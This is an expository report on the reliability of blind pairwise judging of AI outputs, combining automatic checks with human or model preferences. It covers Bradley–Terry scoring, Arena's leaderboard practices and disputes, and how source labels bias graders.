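# Blind pairwise judging of AI outputs: how reliable it is and how to combine it with automatic checks

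## Why evaluations use both automatic checks and human or model preference

An evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores its outputs. A program can do part of the scoring. It can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or run code and check the result. No such procedure exists for judging whether an explanation is clear or whether the next person to maintain the code will be able to follow it. For qualities like these, evaluators often show a judge two attempts at the same task, without saying who made them, and ask which is better. The judge may be a specialist, a member of the public or another AI model. Many evaluations now rely on both automatic checks and judges' preferences, which fail in different ways and are hard to combine.

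### One task and what a program can score in it

A coding task in *Research Update* (2025) by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, shows the division well. The open-source JavaScript library stdlib-js needed a function that returns the part of a text between two given positions. JavaScript's built-in function for this miscounts emoji. A family emoji looks like one character but is several codes joined together, so the built-in function can split it. The new function had to count visible characters, which programmers call grapheme clusters.

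A human developer wrote the function and 26 tests. One test confirms that the function takes exactly three arguments. Another slices "hello" from position 0 to position 3 and checks that the result is "hel". Others count positions backwards from the end of the text, or extract the family emoji from a row of three emoji and check that it comes back whole. An AI agent, a model that works through a job on its own using tools, then wrote its own version without seeing the tests. That version passed them, and METR considered the two versions functionally identical.

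Side by side, though, they are easy to tell apart. The agent's version is wordier. It checks the types of its arguments when it has no need to, and it counts the clusters itself although the library already has a function that does so. METR's reviewers also had to decide whether the change came with adequate tests of its own, whether the documentation met the project's standards, and whether anything else would stop a maintainer from merging it, that is, accepting it into the project. Some of this is open to a program and some is not, and the line often runs through the middle of a single quality:

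| Quality of the code change | What a program can score | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct slicing | The 26 tests | Inputs that no test covers |
| The change's own tests | Whether they run, and how many lines they exercise | Whether they cover the cases that matter |
| Documentation | Whether it exists and its examples run | Whether a newcomer could use it |
| Formatting | Nearly everything | Very little |
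| Readability | Length, depth of nesting | Whether the next maintainer can follow it |

Tests are more than a substitute for judgement, because they can catch errors that a grader might miss. Another of METR's tasks came from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates example values for testing software. The agent was asked to make it handle type aliases, which are new names for existing types. Its fix was very short, and METR's review found nothing wrong with the formatting or style. But Hypothesis lets users register their own recipe for generating values of a given type, and the fix ignored any recipe registered for an alias, so two of the human-written tests failed. The human version is longer because it handles that case, and a grader who prefers short code could easily have chosen the agent's broken version.

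### The vocabulary

An *output* is what a system or person produced for a task, such as each of the two slicing functions. Its *source* is who or what produced it, here a developer for one function and a particular version of a model for the other. An *automatic check* is a criterion that a fixed program scores without judgement, such as each of the 26 tests, an exact match with a stored answer, or a word limit.

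In this report, a *grader* is a person or AI model that judges outputs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, also counts programs as graders and compares the three kinds. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts can change from run to run and need calibrating against people. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and somewhat expensive.

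Graders can judge outputs in two main ways. With a *rubric*, they score one output at a time against a list of written criteria. METR's reviewers did this, marking which of five kinds of problem each change had. With a *pairwise verdict*, graders compare two outputs for the same task and say which is better or call a tie.

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), a dataset of legal tasks on which lawyers used both rubrics and pairwise comparison, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. A rubric provides a documented reason for every score but misses whatever its author failed to foresee. Pairwise verdicts can reflect qualities that experienced people recognise but would struggle to list. However, once an evaluator combines them into a ranking, it is hard to recover why any output won. METR's fifth criterion covers any other problem likely to prevent a merge, which suggests that a complete list is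 hard to write even for code.

*Blinding* means hiding the source of outputs from graders. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote one of the slicing functions may look for faults typical of models, or may forgive them, and in either case the verdict depends partly on the source.

A *mixed evaluation* uses both automatic checks and pairwise verdicts. Evaluations of code more often combine automatic checks with a rubric. In Anthropic's worked example, the task is to fix a login system that accepts an empty password. Tests confirm that the system now rejects empty and missing passwords, other programs scan the code for errors and check the security log for the blocked attempt, and a model grades code quality against a rubric. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, describes a benchmark that also uses tests and rubrics to decide whether a maintainer would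 merge a change. These designs raise nearly all the same problems as a mixed evaluation, because they also have to reconcile a program's result with a grader's opinion.

### Agreeing and being wrong

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement, with the same or different graders, gives the same result. *Validity* is the degree to which the measurement tracks the quality its designers want to measure. People often confuse the two, partly because reliability is much easier to quantify.

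Suppose a task calls for a spreadsheet of a firm's yearly costs and a one-page memo reporting the total. An evaluator has ten pairs of outputs. In each pair, one memo reads smoothly but gives the wrong total because the sum in its spreadsheet leaves out a row, while the other memo is stiff but correct. Three graders read only the memos, and all three pick the smooth one every time. They agree perfectly, but if accuracy matters most in a cost report, every verdict is wrong. Adding thirty more graders who also skip the spreadsheets would make the result look more reliable, but it would still be wrong. A short program that adds up the column would have caught the error.

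Suppose instead that graders do open the spreadsheets but are hurried, so that each picks the better output with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Two of them agree on a given pair with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, far below the perfect agreement of the first group. Yet the majority in a panel of eleven picks the better output about 92% of the time, and two separate panels of eleven would agree with each other on about 86% of pairs. The panels do better because independent errors largely cancel when there are enough graders. The calculation depends on that independence, since adding graders does not cancel errors they share.

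Agreement between graders is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of validity. *JUDGMENTBENCH* warns that graders may converge on surface cues only loosely related to quality. They may also converge on a real quality that is not the one the evaluation is meant to measure. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) describe an exercise in which school students and teachers separately compared reports of a chemistry experiment. Each group was consistent, but the students rewarded recall of facts while the teachers rewarded scientific explanation.

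Some advocates of comparison in school assessment resist the distinction, arguing that there is no better evidence of an essay's quality than many experts agreeing that it is better than another. This argument has some force for persuasiveness or elegance, where it is hard to name any standard beyond what competent readers recognise, and a rubric is only somebody's attempt to write that recognition down. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs object that the argument depends entirely on who counts as an expert, which its defenders seldom define. They also see a tension in discarding judges who disagree with the rest when the method is justified by the collective view of all of them. The memo example raises a further difficulty, because those graders would presumably have changed their verdicts if they had opened the spreadsheets. Their unanimous choice therefore did not even represent their own considered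 opinion.

### Where comparative judgement comes from

*Comparative judgement* measures things by collecting verdicts on pairs of them. It began in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how sensations relate to physical quantities, where experimenters asked people which of two weights felt heavier. Louis Thurstone taught psychophysics at the University of Chicago in the 1920s and found it dull. He recalls in his later essay *The Measurement of Value* that he replaced the weights with livelier questions, such as which of two offences is more serious. Since offences, unlike weights, have no physical scale to check the answers against, he spent months looking for an equation that would build a scale from the answers alone.

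He published it in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone starts from the observation that the same person, shown the same pair on different occasions, does not always give the same answer. He supposes that each thing produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer chooses whichever impression is higher at that moment. If two things are far apart on the scale, the fluctuations rarely reverse their order and the verdicts are nearly unanimous. If they are close, the verdicts split. The proportion of verdicts therefore carries information about distance:

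$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two things on the scale, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impression of each fluctuates. The correlation $r$ is positive when the two impressions tend to be too high or too low together. $x_{12}$ is the observed proportion of verdicts for the first thing, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the simplest case, with equal fluctuations and $r = 0$, the distance $S_1 - S_2$ is $1.41\,x_{12}$ in units of $\sigma$.

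In a companion paper, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone uses an example to show how his formula captures differences that a ranking would miss. Suppose 90% of judges consider crime A worse than crime B, and 55% consider B worse than C. The formula puts A about 1.81 units above B, but B only about 0.18 above C. For his experiment, he arranged 19 offences into all 171 possible pairs and had 266 students underline the more serious one in each, guessing if they had to. The resulting scale measured seriousness as the students saw it, and Thurstone wrote that the group's judgement might be "quite wrong when looked at from the standpoint of objective checks or standards".

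Later writers often credit Thurstone with the idea that people tell two things apart more dependably than they place one thing on a scale. *JUDGMENTBENCH* does so, citing his 1927 law. Thurstone did not claim this in his 1927 paper, but his formula helps show when it would be true. Ranking two essays involves two impressions, and so two errors, whether a grader compares them directly or rates them separately. The methods differ in $r$, the correlation between those errors. A grader in a generous mood overrates both essays at once, and in a direct comparison the generosity cancels. If both impressions have standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the difference falls from $1.41\sigma$ at $r = 0$ to $\sigma$ at $r = 0.5$. Contrast pushes $r$ below zero, because a very good essay can make its neighbour look worse than it is. For complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings,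 Thurstone thought it safe to set $r$ to zero, where this particular advantage of direct comparison disappears.

Comparison also reduces the effect of differences in strictness, since a strict marker and a lenient one can give the same essay very different marks and still agree about which of two essays is better. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs accept this, but they find that researchers who assert a general human talent for comparing seldom cite anyone except Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming held that people compare better than they rate, but he thought their comparisons "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can tell which of two things is greater but hardly by how much. Thurstone worked with things that observers could take in almost at a glance. Someone comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up measuring both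 against a private standard, which the method was supposed to avoid. Pairwise judging of long AI outputs therefore has to be justified by evidence about such outputs, because Thurstone's 1927 theory does not provide it.

Examiners adopted the method for marking essays anyway. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, presented it partly as a return to older habits, noting that the custom of scoring students' work is little more than two centuries old. How best to mark essays is still an open question, and Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, examine pairwise judgement alongside rank ordering and a simpler form of marking. Machine translation researchers separately developed something close to a mixed evaluation. From the late 2000s, the field's main annual competition had people rank rival translations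 of the same sentence, while programs scored the translations by their overlap with a reference version. The organisers later replaced ranking with ratings of individual translations.

Pairwise comparison is now used in AI for both training and evaluation. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model, a close relative of Thurstone's equation, from a 1929 paper on the playing strengths of competitors to current rankings of language models. The outputs being compared have also grown. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation and consider structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

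Anyone who reads that one system beat another in a mixed evaluation first needs to know whether the same graders a week later, or different graders of the same kind, would choose the same winner. If they would, the next question is whether they are judging the intended quality or something that merely accompanies it, such as smooth prose. An automatic test adds little when graders already notice and penalize the faults it detects, such as broken code. When they overlook those faults, the test provides information that adding more graders would not, and the evaluator has to decide how much good style can make up for a wrong answer, if at all.

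## How pairwise verdicts are collected and turned into scores

The best-known collection of pairwise verdicts on AI outputs belongs to Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, which was called LMArena for a while. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that users have submitted more than 10 million comparisons and that the company earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by selling analyses to AI developers and other businesses. Its customers therefore include companies whose models it ranks. Arena documents its methods in unusual detail, and a small private evaluation follows much the same steps.

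### From tasks to verdicts

The evaluator first needs a sample of tasks. A law firm choosing a model would draw them from its own work, while Arena takes whatever its users ask. Some requests recur often, so Arena limits how many votes it keeps on the most frequent ones. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this removes about 10% of all votes.

The next step is to choose which pairs to compare. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and judges don't have to judge them all. But Fang and colleagues point out that a chain of comparisons must connect every system to every other. If five of the systems are compared only with each other, the verdicts contain no information about how those five rank against the rest.

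A program then decides at random which output appears on the left. Graders may still favour the left side, but this helps all systems equally, though it moves every result a little towards 50%. In May 2026 Arena reported that voters favoured the left side in one new type of vote, and added a term to its statistical model to estimate and remove this bias.

The grader reads both outputs and records a win, a loss or a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where users learn the models' names only after they vote. The evaluator should store the task, the grader and the exact version of each system with each verdict, because some calculations below depend on knowing which verdicts share a task or a grader.

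### Win rate, Elo and the Bradley–Terry model

The simplest score is the *win rate*, the share of a system's comparisons that it wins. The win rate ignores how strong the opponents are. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. A fourth system, D, beats C in 65 of 100 and is never compared with A or B. D has the highest win rate of the four, even though its only opponent usually lost to B.

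The *Bradley–Terry model* corrects for this. It gives each system $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(s_j - s_i)}$$

The formula is easier to follow in odds, the ratio of wins to losses. The odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $\exp(s_i - s_j)$, so adding score differences multiplies the odds. A beats B at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B beats C at the same odds. A should beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69% of the time, although the two were never compared directly. (Thurstone's equation, which uses a normal curve instead, also gives 69%.) D beats C at odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86, so the model ranks A above D.

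To fit the scores, a program looks for the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, it maximises

$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

The scores that maximize the likelihood make each system's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Finding them is a form of logistic regression, so standard statistical software can do it. If a system has won every comparison, a higher score always fits its record better, so no finite score is best. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, includes an optional penalty on large scores, which keeps the solution unique when there are few verdicts.

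*Elo*, the rating system used in chess, has the same curve but updates the scores after every game:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + K(y - p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $p$ is the probability of winning implied by the scores before the game, and $K$ sets the step size. An unexpected win moves the score more than an expected one. The order of the games also matters. If two players start at 1000 points and each beat the other once, then with $K = 32$ the winner of the second game finishes about three points ahead.

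Giving the latest results extra weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a fixed version of an AI model. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that an Elo-style score never converges, which is useful when verdicts are drifting but a drawback when there is a stable value to find. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all its votes at once. It then multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1000 to make them look like chess ratings, and many people still call them Elo scores. On the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, A leads B by 70 points.

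Evaluators also have to decide how to count ties. Suppose A beats B 25 times, loses 5 times and ties 70 times. They often count a tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 60%, the same score as 60 wins and 40 losses. If they discard the ties, A has won 25 of 30, or 83%. Fang and colleagues also list models that give ties their own probability. In one, which Davidson published in 1970, ties are most likely between equals, and an extra parameter sets how common they are overall. For this pair, the model puts A's odds of winning rather than losing at 5 to 1 and predicts a tie 70% of the time. Someone deciding whether to pay more for A would want both numbers, since A is rarely worse than B but usually makes no difference.

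### How much 100 verdicts are worth

If the verdicts are independent, winning 60 of 100 gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} \approx 0.049$ and a 95% confidence interval from 50.4% to 69.6%, which barely excludes 50%. The prediction that A beats C 69% of the time depends on both the A–B and B–C comparisons, so its interval is wider, from 56% to 80%. A hundred direct comparisons of A with C would estimate that rate more precisely than the 200 that go through B.

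Verdicts are often not independent. Suppose the 100 verdicts on A and B cover only 20 tasks, with five graders on each. The five graders see the same two outputs, and if A happened to do well on that task, most of them will notice. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between verdicts on the same task and $m$ the number of verdicts per task. The $n$ verdicts then carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{100}{1 + 4 \times 0.3} \approx 45$$

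independent ones when $\rho = 0.3$. The interval for A's 60% widens to between 46% and 74%, and it now includes the possibility that B is better.

Hiring more graders would not help much. With 20 tasks and this correlation, even an unlimited number of verdicts would give only as much information as about 67 independent ones, while a single verdict on each of 100 tasks would give as much as 100. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually add tasks, keeping enough repeated judgements to measure how much graders agree. Verdicts from the same grader can also be correlated, which reduces the effective sample size in the same way.

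In practice nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. One way around this is the *bootstrap*, which draws whole tasks at random from the evaluation, allowing repeats, and refits the scores. Doing this a thousand times shows how much the scores vary. Drawing individual verdicts instead would hide the clustering within tasks. Clustering is less of a problem in Arena's text rankings, where each pair of answers receives one vote. Arena bootstrapped its votes until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that it found gave nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

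These intervals matter when scores are close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Arena's two leading text models in the first week of September 2026 as Claude Fable 5, at 1507 ± 5, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 1505 ± 4. On the chess scale, a model with a two-point lead would be expected to win 50.3% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. All of the top ten scored above 1492, so the leader would be expected to beat the tenth model only about 52% of the time.

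Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below. This rule is cautious because it separates two models only when their intervals don't overlap. Models with intervals of ±5 and ±4 points must be more than nine points apart, whereas a direct test of the difference would need a gap of only about 6.4 points if their errors are independent.

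### What the scores leave out

Bradley–Terry scores are relative to the other systems in the comparison. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and the evaluator has to set the level by some convention, such as making the scores sum to zero. Four excellent systems compared with each other could receive the same scores as four useless ones compared with each other. A tie between two correct answers also counts the same as a tie between two wrong ones. To give the scale a reference point, an evaluator can include work of known quality, such as a professional's, and report how far above or below it each system scores.

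The scores also depend on the mix of tasks and graders. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from conversations already under way. Arena noted that these conversations involve longer and harder requests and warned that scores might shift slightly, although the models had not changed.

A more serious limitation is that the model puts systems in a single order from best to worst, so no set of scores can reproduce majority preferences that form a loop. For example, one grader might rank three systems A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each grader is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This could easily happen if A is the most accurate, B the clearest and C the most thorough, and the graders care about different things.

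The fit still returns scores when preferences form a loop. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons. With 100 verdicts on every pair, all three systems receive the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the evaluator instead collects 1,000 verdicts on A and B, and still 100 on each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, although the graders' preferences haven't changed. It predicts that A beats C 54% of the time, when C actually wins 60%.

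Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores matches the true preferences, fitting finds the closest approximation the model allows. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the scores depend partly on how often the evaluator compares each pair.

Since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to votes on frequently compared models. According to its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the scores therefore "remain unbiased" however Arena chooses the pairs. Equal weights would stop the extra verdicts on A and B from deciding the ranking, but the three systems would then tie again, and a reader of the leaderboard would think they were equally good.

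An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing the predicted and observed win rates for every pair. The scores of 20 systems contain only 19 free parameters, because their overall level is arbitrary, but they are used to summarize 190 win rates. When a few important pairs fit badly, it is better to report their observed win rates directly.

### Giving better graders more weight

The methods described so far count every grader's verdicts equally. Two methods from 2026 estimate each grader's reliability from the verdicts alone, without known correct answers. Their inventors tested both on model graders.

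Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the difference between two scores by a number $\gamma_k$ that belongs to grader $k$:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j))}$$

If two systems' scores differ by one unit, a grader with $\gamma = 2$ picks the better one 88% of the time, and a grader with $\gamma = 0.2$ only 55%. The program fits the scores and the $\gamma$ values together. Graders who agree with the ranking implied by all the verdicts get a high $\gamma$, which gives their verdicts more influence on that ranking.

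In simulations where graders differed in this way, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 95% intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time. More data made this worse because the intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong estimate. The weighted model's intervals still contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

The results on real verdicts are less decisive. Xu and colleagues had ten model graders judge answers from 20 models from 2023, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955 with weighting and 0.9699 without. Both are high, but with 20 models, 0.9955 can mean as few as three swaps between neighbours, and 0.9699 means several times as much disagreement. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues count as a correction. However, GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the next model 0.725, with intervals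 about 0.4 wide.

They also report that weighting narrowed the intervals from 0.278 to 0.264 on average. But it shrank the range of scores proportionally more, from about 1.93 to 1.31, so the intervals became wider relative to that range. This comparison is therefore poor evidence that weighting separates the models more sharply.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, divide the difference between scores by a number $\sigma_k$ for each grader, which amounts to the same thing with $\gamma_k = 1/\sigma_k$. Their method, BT-sigma, replaces the bare verdict with the probability that a model grader assigns to each choice. This restricts it to models that expose those probabilities, and Qian and colleagues used eight small ones with public weights. The graders compared 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles, and the resulting rankings were set against human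 scores:

| How the eight graders' probabilities were combined | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.452 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 0.494 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a common scale, and only about a fifth came from weighting the graders. Weighting is still useful because it needs no human labels.

The estimated reliability, $1/\sigma_k$, correlates more strongly with a grader's consistency than with its accuracy. To measure consistency, Qian and colleagues counted how often each grader's preferences among three outputs formed a loop, with the first preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Across the eight graders, $1/\sigma_k$ had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from loops and 0.72 with agreement with people.

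The graders' verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. When they judged how engaging chatbot replies were, loops (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) appeared at an average rate of 0.44. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 0.25, so random error alone is unlikely to explain the loops. Some verdicts presumably changed with the order in which the replies appeared.

A grader can also be consistently wrong. Either method would rate the three graders who read only the memos, not the spreadsheets, as highly reliable, and a fourth who checked the sums as erratic. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without correct answers to compare with, no method can distinguish a consistent majority that shares a bias from a minority that is right.

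### Small leads and private tests

Close leads at the top of a ranking can depend on very few votes. Suppose one model leads another by two points, which implies about 503 wins in 1,000 comparisons. Deleting seven of those wins would put the other model ahead. A confidence interval would already show that this lead means little, but collecting more data does not remove the problem. A lead that is only just statistically significant over $n$ votes amounts to about $1.96\sqrt{n}$ more wins than losses, which is 196 votes out of 10,000 (2%) or 1,960 out of a million (0.2%). As the number of votes grows, a smaller share of mistaken or malicious votes can therefore reverse a barely significant lead, provided they all favour the same side. For this reason, Arena screens out users with statistically abnormal voting patterns and conversations in which someone asks a model for its name.

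Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing what to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons of 243 models and found that a few companies had privately tested many variants of a model before releasing one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Companies could withdraw variants that scored badly, and those scores were never published. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this.

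Choosing the highest of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when the variants are identical. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical entries will be about 20 points too high on average. Errors of that size are realistic for a new entry. In one example from the dispute, the same model entered twice scored 1069 and 1054, each with a margin of error of around 20 points or more.

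Arena replied that the gain is much smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. This is right for identical variants, because the new votes don't include the luck that got one variant selected. But real variants differ, so a company that tests 27 of them learns which one Arena's voters like best, and new votes from the same public will not remove that advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting to Arena. They disagree about whether voters' preferences are a good measure of quality, and collecting more votes cannot resolve that.

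Singh and colleagues also argued that access to Arena's data gives an advantage. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and is graded by a model rather than by human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can raise a model's score on this kind of test, but not how much it would change the model's public ranking.

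Arena also disputed the paper's figure for the share of open models, mostly because of a difference in definitions. Arena said the paper put the share at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper gives a separate estimate of 29.7% for models with public weights, which brings the total to 38.5%.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant it tests and cap the number a company may test at once, perhaps at three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score has settled. Arena has, however, changed when it marks scores as provisional. In May 2025, a score counted as provisional only if more than ten variants had been tested in parallel (LMArena, 2025). Since September 2025, any model tested anonymously has carried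 a "preliminary" label until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found 205 that had disappeared without notice.

LMArena released the code that computes its rankings, so anyone can check the arithmetic. In its May 2025 policy, it also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but its current policy mentions only "a fraction of the data". The current policy also doesn't require LMArena to disclose how many variants a company tried before the one on the leaderboard.

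## Hiding the source of an output from the grader

Hiding the models' names, as Arena does until a user votes, removes the most obvious clue to the source. But a file's properties, the layout of the page and the prose can still reveal it.

### A blinding procedure

In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) hid the source of each answer from model graders by asking every model for plain text, removing identifying details, giving the answers neutral labels such as "Answer 1", shuffling their order separately for each grader, and keeping the key to the labels where the graders could not access it. This basic procedure may be nearly enough for short chat answers, but documents, spreadsheets and code changes can contain the source's name in many more places.

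Suppose an evaluator is comparing two models on the cost memo and its spreadsheet. The spreadsheet file may record who created it, when, and with what program. A code change would carry an author's name and sometimes a line crediting the tool that wrote it. Copying the content into a new file with a random name is safer than deleting these fields one at a time, because the evaluator doesn't need to know them all.

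The evaluator then looks for outputs that name or describe their source. A program can search for the names of models and companies, and someone who will not be grading can read a sample to see what the search missed. Some clues still remain. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that em dashes, first-person phrasing and a model naming itself may have revealed some sources in GDPval. If no answer to a task can avoid revealing the source, the evaluator should drop that task for both models before seeing any verdicts on it.

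Graders should see both outputs in the same font and viewer. Each output should appear all at once, since the speed at which text appears can identify a model. The program that puts the outputs on random sides should also relabel them for every pair. If one model is always "System 1", a grader who finds it long-winded in the first five tasks will expect the same in the sixth.

The evaluator should also hide the results of the automatic checks from graders. A grader who hears that the left-hand memo failed the arithmetic check will nearly always choose the other one, and the evaluation will then count one fault twice. Graders should still receive the spreadsheet, so they can find the missing row on their own. The evaluator should withhold the study's hypothesis too, because a grader who knows that the developer expects the new version to be more concise may start looking for concision.

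When both outputs come from models, the evaluator needs to hide only the models' identities. Graders can know that both outputs are machine-written, because any general dislike of AI prose applies to both. When one output is a professional's work, the evaluator has to hide which one the human wrote, and a single clue in either output reveals the source of both.

### What knowing the source does to verdicts

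Clinical trials face the same problem when the person assessing a patient's outcome knows which treatment the patient received. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials, 83 in all. The odds ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.86 times those from blinded ones, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.92. If blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically report about 0.69. For outcomes on a continuous scale, one study found that unblinded assessment shifted results by 0.2 standard deviations in the treatment's favour.

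Comparing blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials gives a similar average, 0.82, but the two groups of trials may also differ in other ways. The one study in the review that adjusted for such differences found no clear effect (1.04, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.22). Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty of the within-trial evidence as moderate and that of the rest as low or very low.

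The size of the effect also depends on how subjective the outcome is. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01, practically no bias, in studies that pooled objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio was 0.64, with a wide interval of 0.43 to 0.96. An assessor who knows the treatment can hardly miscount deaths but can easily overestimate the improvement in a patient's mood. In a mixed evaluation, blinding matters for the pairwise verdicts, which resemble the judgement of mood, rather than for the automatic checks, which resemble the count of deaths. The verdicts have to be blinded from the start because, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably remove the bias afterwards.

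For AI outputs, the most informative experiments attach false source labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had GPT-4, now an old model, write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. They asked 556 people and 13 models whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched the intended style. One group of graders saw no labels, and the interface never mentioned AI to the people in that group. A second group saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped.

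| Labels shown | Human graders choosing GPT-4's version | Model graders choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same throughout, so the labels must have caused the differences. People chose a passage 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labelled human-written rather than AI-written, and models chose it 34.3 points more often. True labels alone would have been enough to turn the human graders' modest preference for GPT-4 into a slight preference for Queneau. Model graders were still biased when Haverals and Martin replaced the names Queneau and GPT-4 with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored".

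People do not always respond this way. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories labelled as human, labelled as AI, or unlabelled. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and did not differ reliably. But with about 250 readers, the study could easily have missed a half-point difference between the human and AI labels. Contrasting labels on two side-by-side passages may also draw more attention to authorship than a label on a single story.

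Model graders change their ratings when a label says only whether the work is their own or another model's. In Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rated one another's selections. The elements were already written, so the selections contained none of the models' own prose. Calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its rating by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. All ten models favoured selections labelled as their own. With research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

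*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested the effect of source labels even more cleanly by giving model graders two summaries from the same model, labelled as coming from different kinds of system. Five open models shifted between 29% and 51% of their probability towards the choice the label favoured.

A filename alone can change a grader's marks. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) submitted four documents to Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon under names such as "Document_from_Claude" and "Document_from_Chen". The models gave 10,944 marks for writing quality, each out of ten. The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points. On one document, though, Sonnet's average mark varied by 0.85 points depending on the filename. For comparison, its averages for the best and worst of the four documents were only 1.9 points apart.

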